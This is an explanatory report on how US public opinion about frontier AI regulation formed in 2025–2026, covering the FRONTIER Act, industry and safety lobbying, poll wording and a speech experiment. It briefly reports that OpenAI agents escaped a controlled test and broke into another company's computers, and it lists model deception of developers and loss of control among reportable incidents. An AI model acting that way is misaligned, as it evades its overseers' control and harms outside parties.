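# How Public Opinion on Frontier AI Regulation Forms and Shifts Under Advocacy and Lobbying Campaigns

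## The dispute over frontier AI rules and the terms used to study it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, currently the newest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments disagree about what special rules these systems need, if any. In the United States, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-safety laws. Companies, investors, advocacy groups and politicians all try to move public opinion, and two kinds of research help assess whether they can. Pollsters and experimenters measure what people think and how messages affect their opinions. Modellers write mathematical rules for how opinions spread between people and work out what those rules imply.

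### What the proposed rules would do

Most of the proposals in dispute appear in one bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Congress had not passed it by December. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which must exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers' duties increase with the size of the company. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

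The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Job losses, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children mostly fall outside this definition, though much of the public argument is about them.

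Policies on safety testing before release vary in strictness. The bill would require large developers to assess whether each of their models could pose a catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when releasing it. The government would license some of the auditors, but not the models. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that President Trump signed a milder measure in mid-2026, an executive order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier systems.

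The bill would require two kinds of outside audit. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check that it follows its own published safety plan. Regulators would set minimum contents for the plan, but a company could still pass by following a modest one. Very large developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. That standard is loose. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports two practical difficulties with audits. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said lawmakers there were weighing how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry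 Association (CCIA), a trade group, wanted lawmakers to say first what an audit would measure.

Incident reporting would require developers to tell the government when something has gone wrong. The bill's list of incidents covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), loss of control over a model, actual catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

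Proposals for a slowdown are harder to define because they vary widely in scope. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a particular model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding. In a general slowdown, all the leading developers would hold back more capable systems for a time, but the bill's summary contains no provision for this. A poll respondent who says AI should "slow down" could mean either suspending a particular model or a general slowdown.

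The remaining proposal concerns preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The July bill would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. In November Trahan published a revised summary with floor preemption, under which the federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. The July wording would probably have overridden a state rule requiring fuller incident reports than the federal law did, but the November wording would preserve it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the longer history. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December an executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in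 court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Who campaigns, and for what

The best-known industry campaigner is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates). Its money comes mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*. Its stated mission is to "oppose policies that stifle innovation", and it wants a single national framework for AI regulation. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), its leaders present fast development and light regulation as crucial to economic security and the race against China.

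Public First Action is on the other side of the dispute. It is a nonprofit with several affiliated political committees, and its largest disclosed donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation in February 2026, it listed the priorities it shared with the group: transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. By July, Anthropic (2026) was arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough. It asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, and a government power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm.

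The labels "anti-regulation" and "pro-regulation" don't fit these two groups, because both accept some safeguards and want children protected online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Public First Action's head, Brad Carson, says that preemption would be natural if Congress produced a comprehensive law. Leading the Future supports New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. But it spent heavily against Alex Bores, the state legislator who helped to lead the act, in large part because he had pushed for a stronger version, before Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to soften the reporting duties and the penalties. The two sides disagreed about how strict the law should be, so a yes-or-no question about "regulating AI" would not have distinguished them. Leading the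 Future has also endorsed three Democrats who all say that AI needs regulating, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Anthropic says the rules it favours would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the industry, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public that she thinks the political fight mirrors the business rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two claims are compatible. Other companies and trade groups have narrower aims. Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and trade groups such as CCIA mostly want a single standard that their members can follow in all fifty states.

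Safety advocates care most about how strong the duties are and what happens to state laws before federal rules replace them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, responded to the July bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

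Labour, consumer and child-safety groups focus on everyday harms. In April 2026, advocacy organisations urged Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support, citing rising costs, harms to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies. Preemption worries these groups because many existing protections are in state law. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier and much broader draft that included a three-year limit on state laws about AI development. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American trade unions) and the consumer group Public Citizen were among those who questioned the limit. Even politicians who want to override state laws make an exception for children. The FRONTIER Act would leave state laws protecting minors alone, and the White House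 framework would spare generally applicable child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Politicians also disagree within their parties, Republicans most of all. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader in 2026, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". His conservative colleague Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A proposal from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would both put safety duties on frontier developers and preempt state laws on the same risks, two measures that campaigners often present as opposed. Among Democrats, Ted Lieu spoke of bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing", an objection more to a federal law without substance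 than to a federal law itself. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that Trahan might advance her revised bill without Obernolte.

There is more agreement on frontier AI rules than the advertising suggests. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits. It remains unsettled how heavy the penalties should be, who may halt a model, and whether states may adopt stricter rules.

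### What a campaign can change

Suppose we place people's views on a scale from 0 (no new rules) to 100 (strict rules). This helps separate three effects that people often treat as one when they talk about "shifting public opinion." The scale is crude, because two people at 80 may disagree completely about preemption, with one wanting a strict national law to replace all state laws and the other wanting states to be free to add to it.

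A campaign can change the direction of someone's opinion, meaning which side they take and how far they lean. For example, a voter's support for regulation might fall from 70 to 55 after she hears that state rules will crush small firms. A campaign can also change salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. The voter's support might stay at 70, but AI now ranks with housing costs when she chooses a candidate. Finally, a campaign can change action, so that a person who already held a view and cared about it now votes on it, gives money or calls an official. Each of these can change without the others, so a group with an unpopular position may do better by keeping attention off the issue than by arguing its case. Even a group with a popular position and nobody left to persuade may lose if its supporters don't act.

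Campaigners distinguish between the salience of AI regulation and support for particular rules. Anthropic said in its July announcement that one purpose of its donation was to raise "the salience of this urgent policy debate", and in its February announcement it regretted that few organised efforts existed to mobilise people. Researchers need to make the same distinction when they measure opinion. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll that asked how heavily AI and data centres weighed on people's choice of candidates, which measures salience but not which rules, if any, voters wanted.

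Inside lobbying approaches officials directly and does not depend on changing public opinion, as outside lobbying does. The clearest example of inside lobbying comes from Utah, where Fiefia had written a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the letter mattered. Inside lobbying can also fail. CCIA wrote to request a veto of a broad AI bill in Connecticut, but the governor signed it.

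Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described an outside lobbying plan in which Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, would run advertisements for federal instead of state regulation. Such advertisements name an issue and ask the audience to take a side. Election spending is only partly outside lobbying. Its advertisements address voters, but White argues that a major purpose of the AI super PACs is to warn other candidates what may happen if they take the wrong position. If she is right, a campaign could change a law without changing any voter's opinion about AI, and polls would not detect its effect.

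### How a model represents opinion

An opinion-dynamics model is a mathematical rule for how individuals' opinions change as they hear from others. Each simulated person or organisation is called an agent. In the simplest versions an agent's opinion is one number, and an influence weight sets the share of its next opinion that comes from a given source. With one friend as the only source, the rule is

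next opinion = (1 − weight) × own opinion + weight × friend's opinion.

If an agent at 40 on the scale gives a weight of one quarter to the opinion of a friend at 80, the agent's next opinion is ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 80 = 30 + 20 = 50. The agent has moved ten points, a quarter of the distance between them.

This arithmetic shows how a campaign can influence people it never reached. Suppose the friend had stood at 60 until an advertisement moved her to 80. Without the advertisement, the same rule would have taken the agent to ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 60 = 45 instead of 50, so the advertisement added five points to the opinion of someone who never saw it. A survey comparing viewers with non-viewers would count the agent as unaffected and miss those five points. Asking people where they got their views might not help much, since the agent would truthfully answer that a friend had convinced him. With thousands of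 agents and many rounds of conversation, such indirect effects can add up or cancel out in ways that are hard to guess, but a computer can trace them.

These models rest on many assumptions. The weight of one quarter, for instance, was chosen to make the example easy, not measured. Many models also leave out much of what a campaign involves. Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape*, point out that earlier work usually treats mass media as a constant outside push, or adds agents who never change their minds, whereas a real lobbyist has a limited budget and must decide when to spend it. Their own model includes the budget and the timing, but not the stage at which officials adopt or reject a policy. An opinion in their model is the probability that an agent assigns to a harmful event, such as a damaging climate event, rather than a position on a law.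 Applying the result to AI rules therefore requires assuming that people who think a catastrophe more likely will want stricter rules. Many probably do, but a person can fear the technology and also distrust the regulator, and a campaign that raises her fear may then not change her position on regulation at all.

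## What the public says about regulating AI, and what changed from 2025 to 2026

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more than it does now, and most already did in 2025. Over the following year, support for more regulation grew slightly at most, but the share of Americans who wanted politicians to make AI a priority tripled.

### How much regulation people want

The clearest measure comes from two 2026 surveys of largely the same people by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% of 1,320 adults answered "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much", according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% answered "too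 little" in the first survey, conducted in February and March, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

Other pollsters asked different questions and also found majorities. In an October survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling organisation, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May, and 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 3,526 registered voters in the six days to 5 October. Majorities of both parties supported stricter rules, and 57% of all voters said the Trump administration had not taken the risks seriously enough.

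Many people also think the technology is moving too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". Few want to halt it. The most common preference in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, was to slow down without stopping. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

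These questions concern AI in general, so majority support for more regulation does not establish majority support for the FRONTIER Act. When Navigator Research asked people to choose their two biggest concerns, 44% chose safety and security, a category that combined cyberattacks and scams with dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Thirty-five percent chose the economy, and the same share chose effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to develop skills. The 66% who want more regulation could include both people who want labels on fake videos and people who want outside audits of frontier models.

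### What moved and what stayed the same

Several pollsters repeated a question between August 2025 and October 2026, so each pollster's results can be compared over time. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) gives Navigator's September results on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models.

| What respondents said | Earlier | Later | Source |
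|---|---|---|---|
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (Dec 2025) | 21% (Oct 2026) | Navigator Research |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | 32% (Dec 2025) | 58% (Sept 2026) | Boudreau |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Government should not use AI to choose military targets | 49% (Aug 2025) | 57% (Oct 2026) | Reuters |
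| Want more regulation of AI | 60% (Dec 2025) | 66% (Oct 2026) | Navigator Research |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future | About the same as later (Aug 2025) | 62% (Oct 2026) | Reuters |

The Annenberg comparison is the most reliable because 1,241 people answered both surveys, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the changes in their answers. Among them, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of changes compatible with the data, given sampling error) of 9.0 to 16.1. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, with an interval of −0.3 to 7.1. That interval barely includes zero, but it also includes the six-point rise that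 Navigator measured over a longer period. Support for regulation may well have grown a little, though by much less than opposition to data centres.

Fear of losing control of AI was nearly the same in the two Reuters/Ipsos polls. The polls were fourteen months apart, so fear could have risen or fallen in between and then returned to about the same level.

People's general feelings about AI were less steady. AI's net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) fell from +8 in December 2025 to −9 in September 2026, then rose to +1 by early October, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Net figures make such swings look larger than they are, since the favourable share itself went from 49% to 42% and then to 46%. Still, a campaign that measured only in September and October would have seen AI's image improve,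 even though it was worse in October than in December.

### How much AI matters to voters

Pollsters can measure salience by asking about each issue separately or by making people choose between issues. Asking separately nearly always gives higher figures, and NBC News did so in its exit poll at the November 2026 midterms. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their House vote, including 23% who called them crucial. The issue still ranked last of the five that NBC tested, far behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%.

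The picture is very different when voters choose the single most important issue from a list. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports CNN's results, in which 39% of voters chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. Those shares add up to 100%, so either AI wasn't on the list or almost nobody chose it.

The two results are compatible. Suppose 56 of 100 voters consider AI a major factor, but all 56 care more about the cost of living. All 56 will say AI matters when asked about it alone, but none will name it as their top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports both kinds of result for the same election. Over half of voters called data centres a major factor, but when voters picked one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

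Similar figures from different news outlets don't always confirm one another, because they may come from the same interviews. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that the firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several outlets at once, including AP.

Navigator used a method between these two to measure the rise from 7% to 21%. People chose up to five issues from a list, so AI could count even if it was someone's fourth or fifth concern. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% health care. Newer issues are even less likely to come up in response to an open question, because people have to think of them themselves. In December 2025, respondents to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) listed up to five government priorities in their own words. About seven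 in ten mentioned the economy in some form, 44% immigration and 41% health care.

The NBC figure also combines AI with data centres, which are less relevant to frontier AI rules. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the same percentages as a result about data centres alone. People often oppose data centres for local reasons. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who opposes a data centre for environmental reasons may have no view on whether OpenAI should submit its safety plans to an auditor.

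### Wording and sponsors

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for public oversight of AI, and its polls show larger majorities than Annenberg's. According to AIPI's *New Polling* (2026), 81% of 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" in February 2026, and 6% preferred no regulation. In January, the split was 81% to 8% in ten closely contested House districts.

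Much of the gap comes from the answers people could choose from. On the 0-to-100 scale of strictness, AIPI's question roughly separates people at 0 from everyone above it. Someone at 20 who thinks a few disclosure duties are enough would pick guardrails. Annenberg asked people to compare their view with what the government has already done, so the same person might answer "about the right amount", as 26% did in February and March 2026. Opposition was fairly similar in the two polls, with 8% in Annenberg's survey saying there was already too much regulation, but the polls classify people with moderate views differently.

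Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, published a more optimistic poll. Its pollster, RMG Research, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in May 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. Other polls on AI's effects found more pessimists than optimists, although the shares varied widely. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Annenberg's first survey also let people say the good and bad would be equal, and 32% did, while 17% expected a positive effect on the country and 42% a negative one.

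Sponsorship can't explain the whole difference, because AIPI and Leading the Future asked different questions. Each published a result on a subject where it could expect a favourable answer. Both findings could be right, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want safeguards. To isolate the effect of sponsorship, both groups would have to put identical questions to similar people in the same week. Even then, a group would mislead people if it asked ten fair questions and released only the two most favourable results.

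Removing the middle option also enlarges majorities. After the midterms, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) presented 3,000 voters with pairs of positions labelled progressive and conservative. The position calling for more AI regulation won by 48 points. That would be a split of 74% to 26% if everyone had to choose, as they seem to have done on health care, where the shares of 68% and 32% add up to 100%. A progressive organisation wrote both positions, and a Republican strategist would probably have worded the conservative one differently.

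A list of policies can have a similar effect. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,000 adults who could tick any of seven ideas for AI policy. Only 8.7% said policymakers should do nothing, but no policy attracted a majority. The most popular, taxing AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all Americans, attracted 39.9%.

Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. A person may agree that "AI needs stricter rules" and then that "rules should not slow down innovation". Pollsters reduce this bias by naming both sides in the question, as Annenberg did with "too little" and "too much".

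Small differences in wording also affect how much fear of catastrophe polls find. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% said AI *could* get out of control and risk the future of humankind. In the ABC poll, conducted the same month, 33% said there was a *high risk* of human extinction. Many people seem to think a disaster is possible without thinking it likely. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* found in early 2026 that 52% were extremely or very concerned about AI eventually taking control of humans, which need not mean extinction. A safety campaign could accurately cite the 62% figure while its opponents accurately cite the 33%.

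The polls above cover only Americans, and their levels of support may not apply elsewhere. A German government survey from June 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act, used a blunter yes-or-no question on whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers of its 1,506 respondents with a statistical model of how their beliefs depended on one another. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people considered the planned EU rules adequate, and on their political leanings. The survey is too old to show what Germans think now, but it supports the idea that people's answers in the American polls depend on the rules they think already exist.

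### Safety against the race with China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that regulation will let China overtake the United States. Some pollsters test the appeal of this argument with a forced trade-off, which makes people choose between two things they may both want. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

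Few people want AI developed carelessly, so the first option in both questions is easy to choose. Change Research asked a harder question: whether voters would prefer stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 would. The firm found a similar result in March 2025, which suggests that this preference predates the events of 2026.

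But the 2025 survey also showed majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. The CBS respondents of September 2026 likewise wanted AI development to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. A voter can reasonably want both, and may hope for an agreement that slows both countries or believe that careful companies will win in the end. The trade-off questions show which goal people pick when told they can't have both, but a campaign can still dispute whether they have to choose.

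Questions about candidates have a similar limit. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a late-September Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails. In a real election, voters would also consider that candidate's party, record and position on other issues, such as inflation.

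### How settled these opinions are

Some respondents have no opinion until the interviewer asks for one. They then form an answer from whatever comes to mind, perhaps a news story from that morning or the wording of the previous question. Such answers can change easily, so a majority that depends on them is less stable than it appears.

Most Americans have heard about AI, but they know much less about the people and measures in the policy dispute. In Annenberg's second survey, 76% said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. In October 2026, 65% of Navigator's respondents were unfamiliar with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, and 83% with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. A few days after President Trump's AI summit and executive order, 59% had heard little or nothing about them.

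One way to look for made-up answers is to ask the same people again. Annenberg calculated the correlation between individuals' answers in the two surveys, where 1 means that people kept exactly the same relative positions and 0 means that their first answers did not help predict their second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. It was only 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, which is presumably easier to report than a prediction about the next ten years. Views of AI's overall effect therefore look about as stable as people's reports of their own AI use. Annenberg gave no such figure for the question on regulation.

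People are much less certain about who should regulate AI. In Annenberg's first survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Another 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states. When Fox News offered a wider choice of regulators in December 2025, 26% picked state governments, 24% Congress and 28% the tech industry. In its May 2026 poll, where voters could assign responsibility to several bodies, 39% gave a great deal of it to the states, 51% to the federal government and 54% to the tech industry. Apparent support for a leading state role thus ranges from 15% to 39%, depending on the question. Preemption concerns how power is divided between the federal government and the states, so a claim that the public is for or against it needs closer checking than a claim that the public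 wants more regulation.

Many people who want rules doubt they will get good ones. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May 2026 thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure AI was used appropriately. In October, Navigator asked people to pick up to three regulators they trusted most, and 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency, and 21% chose AI companies. The outside audits in the FRONTIER Act fit that preference if people regard auditors paid by developers as independent.

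### The events of 2026 and the timing of the changes

Several events in 2026 could have changed public opinion. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's computers. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger AI poses to humanity, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Meanwhile, local fights over data centres spread into the midterm campaigns.

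The rise in salience fits that calendar. In Navigator's surveys, the share of people who counted AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Ten of the fourteen points came after the August survey. By 20 September, 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. But candidates were campaigning on data centres in the same weeks, and these national polls can't separate the effect of their speeches from that of the news.

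Annenberg finished its second survey on 19 July, so September's calls for a slowdown can't have caused the increase in opposition to data centres that the survey measured. Local disputes are a more likely cause, and they were already affecting elections by then. In June the president of Utah's state Senate lost his Republican primary after championing an enormous AI campus, Broadband Breakfast reported. Worry about AI had also grown before the incidents of 2026. In December 2025, 63% of respondents to a Fox News poll were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier.

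The recovery in AI's image between September and October is harder to explain. Navigator's October survey followed the White House summit at which Trump argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, and Republicans' views improved more than the average. The summit may have contributed, but most respondents had heard little about it, and the four-point rise in the favourable share could be partly sampling error. Sampling error could also explain part of the change in the Reuters/Ipsos series, in which the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question began in March. The September poll alone had a margin of error of three points.

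## What a single message or conversation changes

Polls could not separate the effects of the news and candidates' speeches in 2026, but experimenters can isolate a message's effect by deciding at random who sees it. In a large sample, the people who see it and the people who don't will be alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the message or from chance.

### Three speeches about AI and jobs

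Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in October and November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They published the results in March 2026 in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper that had not been peer reviewed.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. A control group read nothing, and the other three each read a short speech by a fictitious politician. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain, described both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about their speech correctly before they could continue,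 so they probably took in more of it than someone half-watching an advertisement would.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the speeches. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows each speech's effect compared with the control group, with the first two columns in percentage points.

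| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition | Polarisation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −0.037 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −0.095 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (compatible with no effect) | +0.013 |

The pessimistic speech had the largest effect on demand for intervention, and the result for the optimistic speech is the least certain. Battiston and colleagues write that all these effects on policy preferences also appear in a simpler test that doesn't adjust for characteristics such as age and job. But their table gives the optimistic speech a p-value of 0.095 in that test, which means that if the speech had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up nearly one time in ten, above the usual limit of one in twenty. The effects also varied by country. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention by 5.7 points in the United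 States but had almost no effect in Italy. The pessimistic speech raised it by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and only 2.7 in Germany, where the change could be due to chance.

A person at 0 on the scale from no new rules to strict rules could still want politicians to intervene, because the researchers' list of policies included tax credits for innovation. The closest measure of support for rules combined stronger regulation of AI and social media with breaking up the big technology companies. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, the pessimistic speech raised support for these policies by 2.5 points, the optimistic speech by 2.4 and the balanced speech by 4.8. Warning people about AI therefore raised support about as much as praising AI did. Perhaps any speech on the subject made people think about it, and many of them already leaned towards rules.

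People mostly moved away from the view they had started with. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among those who had earlier written that AI would be bad for jobs. The pessimistic and balanced speeches raised worry about job losses mainly among people who had started out hopeful. This should encourage campaigners who want to change minds, though the participants could not stop listening or hear a reply.

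### Did the speeches discourage people from acting?

The paper's subtitle is "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", and its abstract adds that politicising AI reduces polarisation. Both claims are too broad for the results in the table. The optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign a petition, but the pessimistic speech, which most resembles a campaign for stricter rules, did not. The experiment therefore gives safety or labour groups little reason to fear that their warnings will discourage supporters.

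The fall in willingness to sign is clear only in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced it by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy the declines were between 1.4 and 3.0 points, too small to distinguish from no effect in samples of that size. The pessimistic speech increased willingness to sign in some groups, by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people not in employment, education or training. However, the researchers examined many subgroups, and a few differences of this kind will appear by chance.

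The petition results also rest on what people said they would do. Across all groups, 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% went on to sign the real petitions on Change.org. The researchers could not match those signatures to the speeches, so they can't say whether any speech changed how many people signed.

The claim about polarisation depends on an unusual index. Battiston and colleagues multiply the share choosing the optimistic petition by the share choosing the pessimistic one, and then by four. The index is 1 if half of people choose each petition and 0 if either petition gets no support. If 30% choose the optimistic petition and 40% the pessimistic one, the index is 4 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.48. If a third of the optimists then switch to the balanced petition, it falls to 4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32, even though the pessimists have not moved. Something similar happened after the balanced speech,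 which reduced the share choosing the optimistic petition by 3.4 points and had no clear effect on the share choosing the pessimistic one. The index rose slightly after the pessimistic speech. Because it measures how people divide between petitions about jobs, it doesn't show how far apart Democrats and Republicans are.

The paper suggests its results help explain why politicians had avoided the subject. That explanation may have been right in late 2024, but by the 2026 midterms AI mattered to far more voters, and candidates were campaigning on data centres.

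### Preferences and persuasion

The speech experiment measured persuasion by comparing people who had read an argument with people who had not. Other studies of AI policy also test messages or use random assignment, but they measure only what people already prefer.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features randomly and independently, so they could work out how much each one mattered to people's choices.

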